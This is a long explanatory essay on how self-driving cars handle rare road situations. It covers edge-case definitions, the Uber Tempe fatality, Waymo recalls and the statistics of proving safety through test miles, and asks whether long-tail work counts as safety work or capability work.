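# Rare road situations in autonomous driving, and whether handling them is AI safety work or capability work

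## What the long tail of driving is

In autonomous driving, software steers, accelerates and brakes a road vehicle using cameras, radar, laser scanners (lidar) and often a detailed map. Such software could handle ordinary traffic years before it could handle the many situations that are each rare, such as a flooded road or a police officer waving cars through a red light. Engineers call these situations the long tail of driving. A car that handles more of them hurts fewer people and is also a better product, so people disagree about whether work on the long tail is AI safety work or work to make AI more capable.

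Stop signs illustrate most of the difficulty, because their meaning depends on context. A stop sign on a post at a junction requires a driver to halt, give way and then drive on. When a road worker holds the sign, the driver must stay put until the worker turns it round to the side marked "slow". On the folding arm of a school bus, the sign applies only while the arm is out. Texas law then requires drivers to stop and remain stopped, as the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, points out. A stop sign printed on a T-shirt tells a driver only that a pedestrian is there. Phil Koopman, who has worked in self-driving safety for some thirty years, discusses these cases in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* and adds subtler ones. A crossing guard may let the paddle hang upside down at one side. A pedestrian may rest a hand on a fixed signpost, and software could mistake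 that person for a worker holding a portable sign.

The OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024), an entry in its database of AI incidents, records that Jason Carr, who makes online videos, got cars from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, to halt by wearing a T-shirt with a stop sign on it. According to the car-news site Carscoops, Carr first stepped out from behind parked cars, and viewers objected that the car might simply have braked for a man entering the road. He tried again from the pavement and the car still stopped. At night the results were mixed. Carr guessed that the software took him for a road worker with a sign, and Waymo had not commented. A few filmed passes can't establish what the software detected, but if Carr was right, the obvious fix of ignoring any stop sign worn or held by a person would also make cars ignore road workers' signs.

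Developers already knew about this. *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign* summarizes a 2020 talk by Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI. It mentions stop signs that construction workers wave and stop signs that hang off school buses, and describes the trouble Tesla had with signs half hidden by leaves.

### Edge cases, tails and distributions

Much of the software that drives these cars comes from machine learning. Engineers collect recordings of driving, and a training program adjusts a model until its outputs fit them. The model's behavior in a new situation depends a good deal on whether the recordings contained a similar one.

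Koopman therefore recommends defining an edge case as a situation that is missing from, or under-represented in, the training data. The definition should also cover test data, because a developer whose tests have the same gap will not discover it. In older engineering usage, an edge case is a value at the extreme of its permitted range, while journalists use the term loosely for something odd. A robust system still behaves acceptably when conditions are unusual or have changed.

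Out-of-distribution means unlike a model's training data. In Koopman's example, the training data form two clusters, one from dry roads and one from wet roads. A damp road falls between the clusters, and the model may treat it, more or less arbitrarily, as fully dry or fully wet. A frozen or flooded road falls far outside both, and the model has no basis for any response. The usual remedy is to collect data by driving in the missing conditions.

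That remedy works less well for a situation that can occur in the sampled conditions and is missing only because it is so rare, like spilled oil on an otherwise dry road. Koopman compares the problem to studying a lottery by buying a million tickets. The sample will probably contain no prize of a million dollars or more, though such prizes exist and are the reason people play. Severe crashes are similarly rare per mile, and they matter most for safety.

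The long tail consists of the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together occur often enough to matter. A heavy-tailed distribution is one in which rare kinds of event keep a large share of the total probability, so the share nobody has yet seen shrinks slowly as data grow. Koopman uses the two phrases interchangeably, but they differ in that any driver can observe the long tail, while the heavy tail is a statistical hypothesis. Mobileye, which develops driving systems, describes real-world driving data as heavy-tailed, with mostly routine events and a handful of examples of each rare case. In slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution".

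The shape of the distribution of dangerous situations matters for testing. Koopman's slides compare two worlds, each with one dangerous surprise per million miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, a billion test miles will include each kind about ten times. If there are 100,000 kinds, the same distance will include only about one per cent of them. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, consider the shape irrelevant and object that people in the field invoke the "long-tail challenge" without formally defining it. They attribute the difficulty to rarity itself, because dangerous situations are so few, among so many variables, that most driving data contain almost no information about them. That may well explain why models learn slowly.

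### Four kinds of rare case

Koopman's definition includes rare objects, rare events, rare combinations of ordinary things, and common things missing from the training data. These problems need different fixes.

Most people first picture a rare object. Ed Olson, chief executive of the self-driving company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew the example of someone walking down the street with a disco ball. Koopman has seen stop signs at naval air stations where road traffic waits for jet fighters to cross. Olson thinks general-purpose vision software handles odd objects fairly well, and that cases that depend on human behaviour are harder.

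Rare events include floods and power cuts. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 left traffic signals dark. A commentary at Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, quotes Waymo's explanation that its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally requests human confirmation first. Photographs from that day show robotaxis (ride-hailing cars with no human driver on board) blocking other robotaxis. Such an event puts a large part of a fleet into the same unusual situation at once, so a low rate per mile is a poor guide to how severe the disruption will be.

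In a rare combination, each element is ordinary. Waymo announced one recall in November 2026 after a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions and something then briefly hid the officer from view, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026). Koopman has a milder example from his own driving. He saw a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road, and slowed because something looked off. The dog was on its hind legs, straining against a thin cable leash that he could not see and had been about to drive through. Listing cases in advance works badly because there are so many combinations. A hundred ordinary elements of a street scene make 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible triples, and most drivers could name more than a hundred elements.

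The data also lack some common things. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. In *Dash2Sim*, Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026) argue that the instrumented cars which gather most driving data under-represent roadworks, and they call work zones a persistent failure of commercial systems "even in 2026". Gaps like these are the easiest kind to fix once somebody notices them.

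### "Rare" as an excuse

Koopman's definition is meant to rebut a defense of robotaxi companies. When a video of a robotaxi doing something foolish circulates, the company's defenders tend to call the situation a rare edge case and ask for patience. Koopman answers that how often a situation occurs has no bearing on whether the software was ready for it, and that risk depends on severity as well as frequency. He also argues that "getting lucky doesn't scale," so he doesn't accept the defense that nobody was hurt.

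A large fleet meets rare situations often. A driver who covers 12,000 miles a year would wait about eighty years, on average, for a situation that occurs once in a million miles. NHTSA (2025), the US road-safety regulator, put Waymo's operations at about two million miles a week, so its fleet would meet the same situation about twice a week. When NHTSA investigated a Waymo car that had driven past a school bus's extended stop arm, it reasoned that, with so many miles driven, other similar incidents were likely.

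Tech Brew reports that many robotaxi mishaps do not count as edge cases because the situations are relatively common, and gives school buses as an example. Under Koopman's definition, school buses do count if the training data had few examples of them, however common they are on the road. His definition is better for safety purposes because it directs attention to the training data, which the developer can examine and change.

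This definition has drawbacks, though. Koopman accepts that it makes any mistake by an autonomous car an edge case, unless equipment failure caused it. "Edge case" then comes close to meaning "whatever the software got wrong", and developers can identify one with certainty only after the software has made the mistake. The definition can also lead people to conclude that more training is always the solution, which the school-bus failures make doubtful.

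### Perception, prediction and planning

Driving software has three jobs. Perception works out what is around the car and where. Prediction estimates what other road users will do next. Planning chooses the car's path and speed. Some developers write a separate program for each job, while others train a single "end-to-end" model to do all three, turning sensor data into driving commands. Rare situations affect each of these jobs. In Liu and Feng's example of a jaywalker, a small error in predicting the person's path produces either needless braking or a collision.

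NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's account of why its cars passed stopped school buses. The report is a formal defect filing that covers 3,067 vehicles, and the remedy is a software update. The cars had typically stopped for the bus or were stopping. Waymo's software had a feature to keep the cars from obstructing priority vehicles, including buses, and an August 2025 release changed how the software predicted the intentions of other road users. After that change, the software sometimes classified the waiting car as an obstruction to the bus, and the car drove on while the stop arm was still out. Waymo knew of twelve traffic citations and no collisions.

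On this account, the fault lay in prediction and planning, so a car could detect the sign perfectly and still make the mistake. Buses had not changed, but a new software version made the cars fail in an ordinary encounter. Waymo said its remedy was to give staying put for a school bus priority over getting out of its way. That diagnosis may be incomplete. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA is reviewing the remedy because most of the incidents came after Waymo said it was in place. Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026.

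Ghosh and colleagues offer cleaner evidence that perception is only part of the problem. They rebuilt work zones from dashcam videos in a simulator and gave several planning programs the true position of every object, so the test did not depend on perception. The best planner, a learned model with a rule-based safety check, scored about 60 out of 100 when the simulated traffic reacted to it. The purely learned ones scored between 18 and 40. These were research programs trained on ordinary driving, so the figures do not carry over to commercial cars. But the planners commonly failed to leave the usual lane when the cones required it, which human drivers do without much thought.

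### Who drives, where, and what happens when the car cannot go on

In driver assistance, the automation steers and brakes while a human driver supervises and stays responsible. In driverless operation, nobody on board has to supervise or be responsible for the driving. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels 0 to 5, with driver assistance at levels 1 and 2. The Gradient's *Are Self-Driving Cars Really Safer Than Human Drivers?* explains that the driver doesn't have to watch the road at levels 3 to 5. At level 3, however, a person must still take over within 10 to 60 seconds if the car signals them to.

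The division between driver assistance and robotaxis determines who must handle rare cases. With driver assistance, the person at the wheel is supposed to handle what the software cannot. A robotaxi has no one at the wheel, so its operator needs other ways to handle these situations, such as remote assistance, in which staff at a distance answer queries from the car.

Another way to handle rare situations is to keep the car out of them. The operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and hours in which an automated system may drive, and a company can shrink it quickly. NHTSA (2026) describes a Waymo recall over software that might let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. Waymo had not finished a remedy, so it meanwhile tightened its weather limits and updated its maps.

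When a self-driving car cannot continue its trip, the fallback is to stop where the risk is low, which standards call a minimal risk condition. A stop that is low-risk for the passengers may still block a lane for everybody else. Cruise, then a robotaxi company, told Fortune (2023) that its cars sometimes entered a "fail state" and paused for long periods because they were designed to be cautious when uncertain. San Francisco's transport officials were still hearing about blocked lanes at the time.

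### Safety work, capability work and the overlap

Safety work lowers the chance or severity of harm from a system. Capability work widens what the system can do or brings its release closer. Both definitions depend on what the work does, regardless of the engineers' motives or the name of their department.

Work on rare situations sometimes improves safety without improving capability, or the reverse. Waymo's tighter weather limits made harm less likely but left the cars able to do less. Teaching a car to drive past a man in a stop-sign shirt would smooth the ride, with little gain in safety and possibly some loss if it endangered road workers. Most work on the long tail is harder to classify as one or the other. A car whose perception system learns to detect people in yellow coats is less likely to hit them, and the system is also closer to its deployment threshold, the level of reliability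 at which the developer decides to release it. Liu and Feng say that difficulty with rare dangerous events is a main reason companies that had promised mass production before 2020 failed to deliver. In another 2020 talk, quoted by the computer-vision company Roboflow, Karpathy said that with a product in customers' hands, "you are forced to go through the long tail."

Under these definitions, the same work can be both safety work and capability work. For example, a single improvement might keep a car from hitting a pedestrian and also let the company put a thousand more such cars on the road. The definitions provide no rule for choosing between the labels when somebody has to pick one, for instance to decide whether a safety research budget should pay for the work.

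## Demonstrations, forecasts and the first pedestrian death, 2004 to 2018

The US Congress wanted a third of the military's ground vehicles to be unmanned by 2015, so DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, offered prize money for a race between driverless vehicles. According to *Autonomous Driving in Traffic* (Urmson, Baker and colleagues, 2009), each vehicle had to follow a prescribed route over desert trails and roads in less than ten hours. The course had no moving obstacles, and nobody could drive it beforehand. In March 2004 the course was 142 miles long, and the best vehicle covered 7.4 miles. DARPA ran the race again in October 2005, and five vehicles finished, led by Stanford University's Stanley in 6 hours and 53 minutes.

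The desert vehicles had to be able to drive through standing water. A robotaxi must judge whether to enter the water, which is harder, and Waymo was still recalling cars over flooded roads more than twenty years later.

### The Urban Challenge

DARPA's third race, in November 2007, put the robots in traffic. The 60-mile course ran through the streets of a former air base in Victorville, California, and the robots had to obey the state's driving rules at up to 30 mph. DARPA added traffic with thirty Ford Tauruses, driven by professionals inside safety cages. A chase vehicle with an emergency-stop control followed each robot. The teams received a map of the course two days before the race, but their list of checkpoints only five minutes before the start.

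Of the 89 teams that applied, 35 went through an eight-day qualifying event, where they had to merge into two-way traffic, take turns at four-way stops and find a new route when the road was blocked. Eleven teams started the final, almost half were out by mid-morning, and six finished. Officials stopped one truck moments before it drove into the base's old commissary, and another entry pulled off the road into a carport. The robots from Cornell and MIT bumped sides at low speed while trying to share a lane. A team led by Carnegie Mellon University won with Boss, a converted Chevrolet Tahoe.

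DARPA describes no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights on the course. All the moving traffic consisted of vehicles driven by robots or professional drivers. Boss's software suited these conditions. It discarded moving objects detected too far from a road, and it used the layout of the road network to predict where objects would be more than a moment ahead. That is a sensible way to predict the movement of cars, but people crossing the street do not follow the lanes.

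Boss's builders credited much of their win to handling unusual situations. When the ordinary planner could find no path, a recovery routine took over, using a slower, more flexible planner that could enter the oncoming lane more readily if the situation required. The builders had planned for jammed intersections, disabled vehicles and blocked lanes, all of which a team could list and rehearse in advance.

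### What a good demonstration can show

Suppose a dangerous situation occurs once in a million miles and a certain car always crashes in it. Six such cars on a 60-mile course drive 360 miles in total, so the chance that any of them meets the situation is about 1 in 2,800. If there were a thousand different situations of this kind, each equally rare, the chance that all six cars finish without meeting one would still be about 70 per cent. Someone who drove the same car 12,000 miles a year would meet about twelve of them.

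A demonstration drive without errors is good evidence that a car can handle common situations but almost no evidence that it can handle rare ones. Demonstrations also tend to be easier than ordinary driving because the people running them choose the place, the time and often the route, and developers tune the software to what they expect to find there.

### Google's project and the launch forecasts

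Google began its self-driving car project in 2009 and recruited heavily from the race teams, including Sebastian Thrun, who had led the work on Stanley, and Chris Urmson from the Boss team. Google's cars drove on public roads with an employee ready to take over, so they encountered whatever people did there. In a 2015 TED talk, Urmson, who by then ran the project, showed what one car had recorded when it came upon a woman in an electric wheelchair chasing a duck in circles in the road, and he pointed out that no driving manual covers this.

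The car slowed down, which was all it needed to do. It didn't have to recognize a duck or work out what the woman was doing. A cautious response to anything that moves strangely will handle many unusual situations, provided that the software detects the movement in time.

The public forecasts of those years were mostly about when people would be able to ride in self-driving cars. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, said in September 2012 that ordinary people would experience them within five years. Some did in 2017, in the Phoenix area, with an employee of Waymo (as the project was by then called) in the driver's seat. Urmson told his 2015 audience that his son, then eleven, would be old enough for a driving license in four and a half years, which meant late 2019, and that the team was committed to making sure he wouldn't need one. Waymo opened rides with nobody in the driver's seat to the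 general public in October 2020, in one part of the Phoenix area.

Carmakers' forecasts were worse than Google's. Ford announced in August 2016 that it would have a car without a steering wheel in ride-hailing service in 2021. It missed that date, and in 2022 it gave up on Argo AI, the company developing the software. General Motors said in November 2017 that it would launch robotaxis in big cities in 2019, but its subsidiary Cruise postponed the launch in July 2019. Google's forecasts were more wrong about scope than timing, because a service arrived roughly when predicted but covered only a few suburbs.

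Elon Musk said in October 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but no such drive took place. He told investors in February 2018 that Tesla could have done it with code specialized for that route, but the result would have been brittle. He was probably right, and the same concern applies to anyone else's filmed drive along a chosen route.

Outside observers were over-optimistic too. In *Getting it wrong on self-driving vehicles*, the economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2021), called his own earlier enthusiasm "massively premature", as many of his commenters had told him at the time. Successful desert trials had persuaded him that information technology had finally come to transport, but engineers had solved only the easiest part of the problem. He also admitted to wishful thinking, since he had never liked driving and was nearing the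 age when a self-driving car would be most useful to him. Because Quiggin wasn't selling self-driving cars, his admission is good evidence of how demonstrations mislead an intelligent spectator, though it is weak evidence of what the engineers believed.

### Brooks's neighborhood

In 2017, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars* that fully driverless cars were much further off than the industry and the press believed. He drew most of his examples from his neighborhood in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where one-way streets with cars parked on both sides are so narrow that a single stopped vehicle blocks the road.

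What a driver should do about a stopped vehicle depends on why it stopped, which local drivers work out at a glance. A ride-hailing driver waiting for a passenger will often move up if you honk lightly, but honking at someone who is helping a frail person into a car is rude. A garbage truck will stop again every few yards, so it is best to turn off at the first side street, even if that leads away from the destination. A delivery truck probably won't stop again soon, so it makes more sense to wait and follow it.

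Brooks also describes a morning when construction had closed the only legal way out of his street, so he drove the wrong way down a one-way street. An empty car would have to break the law without a person making that decision. If it didn't, he expected more empty cars to arrive and get stuck behind it. Something similar happened to robotaxis in San Francisco's power cut of December 2025. Brooks also thought no neural network of the time could follow the long series of gestures a police officer might use to clear such a jam.

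None of these situations is exotic. Brooks argued that every neighborhood has its own collection of them, and that there are thousands of neighborhoods, perhaps millions. He doubted that general principles would cover them all, because the cars would still have to perceive what was going on, and legislators would need a lot of trial and error to write suitable rules.

Most of Brooks's examples would leave a car stuck or annoy the people around it, but few would hurt anyone, so they mainly make the service less useful. A company can work around many of them by staying out of Cambridge, or by having remote staff decide what an empty car should do. His argument is stronger against forecasts of driverless cars everywhere than against a service in a few chosen cities. Brooks expected it to be "a very long time" before driverless cars were on the streets. That forecast is too vague to score, but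 the kinds of situation he listed were still causing trouble for robotaxis in 2025 and 2026.

### Tempe, March 18, 2018

At 9:58 on a Sunday evening, a test car belonging to Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Hers was the first death of a pedestrian in a crash with a self-driving car. The car was a Volvo with Uber's sensors and software, on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test loop. One Uber employee, the operator, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. The road was dry and had working street lights. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) contains a timeline from the car's own data:

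| Seconds before impact | What the software took Herzberg for | What it expected or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No predicted path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane, with the traffic |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating several times | Stationary after each change, otherwise moving along the next lane |
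| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the software planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path, with no room left to steer around; the software held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Still in the car's path; an alarm sounded and the software planned a gradual slowdown |
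| 0.02 | | The operator took hold of the steering wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical paper from the same investigation, explains why the software never correctly predicted her path. The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and a goal that depended on its label. It assigned vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no goal to unknown objects and treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded its previous positions and treated it as newly detected.

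Each new label therefore left the software with a single position and no movement. If a label lasted long enough for the software to detect movement, it predicted that an object labelled a vehicle or bicycle would stay in its lane. Herzberg was walking across the road. A line through her successive positions would have led into the car's lane, but the software discarded the earlier positions each time it changed the label.

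The correct label would have helped only partly, because the software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing unless they were near a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from a pedestrian's observed movement if the label stayed the same. The NTSB gives slightly inconsistent accounts of why the software never labeled her a pedestrian. In one passage, it says this was because she was away from a crosswalk and the design made no provision for jaywalkers. In another, it says the software could identify jaywalkers but did not predict that they would cross. The second account fits better with how the software predicted paths, but it leaves the failure to recognize her unexplained. The bicycle may have contributed to that failure.

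### The last second and the missing backups

Uber had limited its software to braking at 7 metres per second squared, about 0.7 g, and to increasing the braking by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. If avoiding a collision required more than that, the software held back all braking for one second. Uber was worried about false alarms making a test car brake violently, and wanted time for the software to check the hazard or for the operator to act. The software did not warn the operator when this second began. After it, the software would brake up to the limit only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gently, since Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe.

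The one-second delay, the best-known detail of the crash, probably mattered less than the four seconds before it, when the software could still have avoided hitting Herzberg. Only 1.2 seconds remained when the delay began, and under Uber's limits the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted force. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking at once, within those limits, would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph, which Herzberg might have survived.

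The Volvo had factory-installed collision warning and automatic braking, but Uber's system switched them off whenever it was driving the car. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with its own system active. The car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. However, Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, ran a similar test on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and left Volvo's system on.

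The operator's phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. She looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

People are bad at watching a machine that seldom fails, and they get worse as the machine improves. The NTSB had already found the same kind of inattention in a fatal 2016 crash involving Tesla's driver assistance. Uber filmed its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. About five months before its 2018 crash, it cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars.

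### Which parts were rare

Some of what happened in Tempe was unusual. Herzberg was crossing at night, in front of a car that would have to slow down for her, with a bicycle without side reflectors. She had a high level of methamphetamine in her blood, which may have affected her judgment. Such a fatal combination was evidently rare on that stretch, since the city had recorded no pedestrian injuries there in ten years and Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles if each trip was a full loop.

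Jaywalking was not rare. Operators told NTSB that they met jaywalkers "routinely", although in another passage the word is "occasionally". During the investigation the city counted 66 pedestrians in one day on about 500 feet of the road, which had no sidewalk, though a nearby concert had probably raised the number. Uber's training course made new operators practice with motorized dummies that stepped out where there was no crosswalk, but its software had no provision for jaywalkers.

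Rarity also doesn't explain why the software discarded an object's previous positions. That was a design decision that could have caused trouble with any object whose label kept changing. The software reported no sensor or system fault during the trip, so everything was working as designed. Engineers have since written standards for hazards that arise without a fault. Relying on one operator and leaving her unsupervised were management failures. Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees at the time but no safety division, and its head of operations doubled as safety manager. The unit had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in the months before the crash, so it also knew about that risk.

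NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety culture as contributing, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. That ranking is debatable, because if inattention is the predictable result of giving one person a dull monitoring job, the employer's design of the job was arguably the main cause. Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed that December, with two people in each car, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* notes that another developer later acquired Uber's self-driving unit. The buyer was Aurora, which Urmson had co-founded after leaving Google.

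By the time testing resumed, Uber had changed its software to keep an object's previous positions when its label changed, to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and to brake at once even if a crash was unavoidable. When Uber replayed the crash with a September 2018 version, the software recognized Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. Uber ran this simulation itself, and the new version included other changes, so the result can't show which change mattered most. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms, but its cars never exceeded 25 mph, so this is weak evidence about the false alarms that had worried the company at 45 mph.

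None of the three changes required recordings of people pushing bicycles across dark roads. The changes would also help with many other unfamiliar objects, including ones nobody at Uber had thought of.

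## Why rare events cannot be tested away

Uber could replay the Tempe crash and check that its new software braked in time, but nobody can replay crashes that haven't happened yet. The obvious way to show that a self-driving car seldom kills anyone is therefore to drive it a long way and count the deaths. Human drivers in the United States cover about 90 million miles for each death, so the distance needed is enormous.

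### Miles without a death

Suppose a car causes deaths at an unknown rate of r per mile, and what happens in one mile doesn't affect the next. The chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − r)^n, which is about e^(−rn) when r is small. After n miles without a death, a statistician can reject every rate that would have made that record less than 5 per cent likely. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the highest rate not rejected is about 3/n. A million miles without a death therefore leaves open a rate of three deaths per million miles, about 270 times the human rate.

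In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate is no higher. This distance comes from setting 3/n equal to the 2013 rate, with the more precise 2.996 in place of 3. *Driving to Safety*, published in 2016 by Kalra and Paddock at RAND, a US research organization, gives the same figure and became the standard reference on the subject. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph, would need 12.5 years to cover the distance.

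The "95 per cent confidence" in such results means that a car with a death rate above the claimed limit would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of so clean a record, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. It is not the probability that the car is safe, which also depends on how likely the car was to be safe before the test.

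Even a car twice as safe as human drivers would usually fail a test that required it to drive 275 million miles without causing a death. It would cause 1.5 deaths, on average, over that distance and have only a 22 per cent chance of causing none. A car ten times as safe as human drivers would pass about three times in four.

Using the current death rate barely changes the result. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the rate for 2025 at 1.10, so the test would take 272 million miles. At the 2024 rate of 1.19, it would have taken 252 million. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) gives 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, or 303 million miles, but first quarters tend to be low. In 2014, the rate was also 0.99 in the first quarter but 1.08 for the whole year, according to NHTSA's table of earlier years. A fleet driving two million miles a week, Waymo's pace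 in 2025, would cover 272 million miles in just over two and a half years.

### Counting deaths

A record with no deaths only puts an upper limit on the death rate. To measure the rate itself, a tester has to count many deaths. Counts of rare, independent events have a standard deviation of about the square root of the count, so with x deaths the 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96/√x as a share of the total. A margin of 20 per cent therefore requires 96 deaths. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that takes 8.8 billion miles, which RAND's fleet of 100 cars would need about 400 years to drive.

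Kalra and Paddock also calculated what it would take to show that a car is better than human drivers. If its true death rate were 20 per cent lower, 5 billion miles would give an even chance of demonstrating the difference, and 11 billion would give an 80 per cent chance. An improvement of 5 per cent would take 215 billion miles. Their results for injuries and crashes are much lower:

| What the test has to show, with 95 per cent confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
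|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, from a record with no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20 per cent below the human one, with an 80 per cent chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet that drives two million miles a week can cover the miles needed to test injury and crash rates within about a year and a half. But the human rates used for comparison are uncertain because many people never report their crashes. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that, accounting for unreported crashes, would double the human crash rate from 190 to 382 per 100 million miles.

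Injury counts also cannot simply replace death counts, because that would require deaths to make up the same share of casualties for the software as for human drivers. Suppose a car avoids nearly all minor collisions but drives at full speed into any object unlike those it has seen before. Until it meets such an object, it will have an excellent injury record despite the risk of a fatal crash.

### Objections to the RAND figures

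People still cite RAND's result, as the security writer Bruce Schneier did in *AI vs. Human Drivers* in December 2025. He took it to mean that side-by-side comparisons with human drivers won't be enough.

The same month, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on a system-safety mailing list, a contributor asked why RAND had assumed only 100 cars. If people drove 100,000 cars for an hour a day on 250 days a year, they would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years instead of 400. The arithmetic is right, but Kalra and Paddock wanted to know what a developer could show before releasing its cars. Putting 100,000 cars on the road is effectively a release, and if the cars were as safe as human drivers, about 96 people would die while the developer gathered the evidence.

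*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) raises a more technical objection, that RAND, Mobileye and Volvo all relied on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This doesn't affect the 275 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock calculated with the exact formula, and the bell curve is accurate enough when there are nearly 100 deaths. The objection does apply to large improvements. For a car 90 per cent safer than human drivers, RAND's formula gives about 70 million miles, in which the car would cause less than a tenth of a death on average. Yet 70 million miles without a death would only rule out rates above 4.3 deaths per 100 million miles, about four times the human rate. The bell curve underestimates the miles needed here, so correcting the error strengthens RAND's conclusion.

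Zhao and colleagues raise the objection that could shorten the test most. Kalra and Paddock count only test miles, but engineers usually have other evidence. Zhao and colleagues ask an assessor to state one belief before road testing begins, such as 90 per cent confidence that the car has met a goal of one hundredth of the human death rate. The assessor then assumes the worst that fits this belief: if the car has met the goal, it has only just done so, and if it has not, it is only just worse than the limit being tested. To reach 95 per cent confidence that the car is within a limit of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, their formula requires 69 million miles without a death if the assessor starts with 90 per cent confidence, 273 million (almost exactly RAND's figure) with 50 per cent, and 476 million with 10 per cent.

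So the saving depends on having good reasons for the initial confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence might come from a simple backup system that can bring the car to a safe stop. If the backup contains no machine learning, engineers can verify it by conventional methods. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, recommends a similar arrangement, in which ordinary software checks the output of the learned part. Such a checker can confirm that the planned path avoids every object the car has detected, but it helps much less with objects the car has missed. Koopman singles out perception as the hardest part to assure. In Tempe, the nearest thing to an independent backup was the Volvo's own automatic braking, which Uber had switched off.

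### New software, old miles

All these calculations assume that the car stays the same throughout the test. Developers change their software all the time, often because of something that happened in testing. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) therefore requires test miles to come from the same software version that the developer wants to call reliable.

In *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) apply the same rule to the common practice of driving, fixing whatever goes wrong and driving on. Aerospace engineers call this "fly-fix-fly". Each fix may introduce a new fault, so a developer relying on road testing alone would have to reset its mileage to zero after every safety-relevant change. They also object to developers who stop counting a failure once they have fixed it, because then no number of failures can count against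 the car.

Waymo recalled its software after an August 2025 release changed how it predicted the intentions of other road users and cars began to drive past stopped school buses. However well earlier versions had behaved around school buses, the miles they drove were no evidence about the new one. Engineers can sometimes keep relying on earlier test results by showing that a change in hand-written code affects only one function. The effects of retraining a neural network are harder to isolate, because retraining alters many of the model's internal numbers at once and may change what the car does in situations unrelated to the fix.

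Discarding all the miles driven before conditions changed also seems wasteful. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) counts them in part, using a worst-case method like that of Zhao and colleagues. In its example, a car has driven in a city through autumn and winter and now faces spring and summer. An assessor is 90 per cent confident that the new season is no more dangerous, since it has fewer difficult situations. On that assumption, 1,000 winter situations without a failure count as much as about 120 summer ones. Additional winter driving helps less and less. If the car has already handled 200 summer situations without a failure, adding the 1,000 winter ones raises the assessor's confidence only from 84 to 90 per cent.

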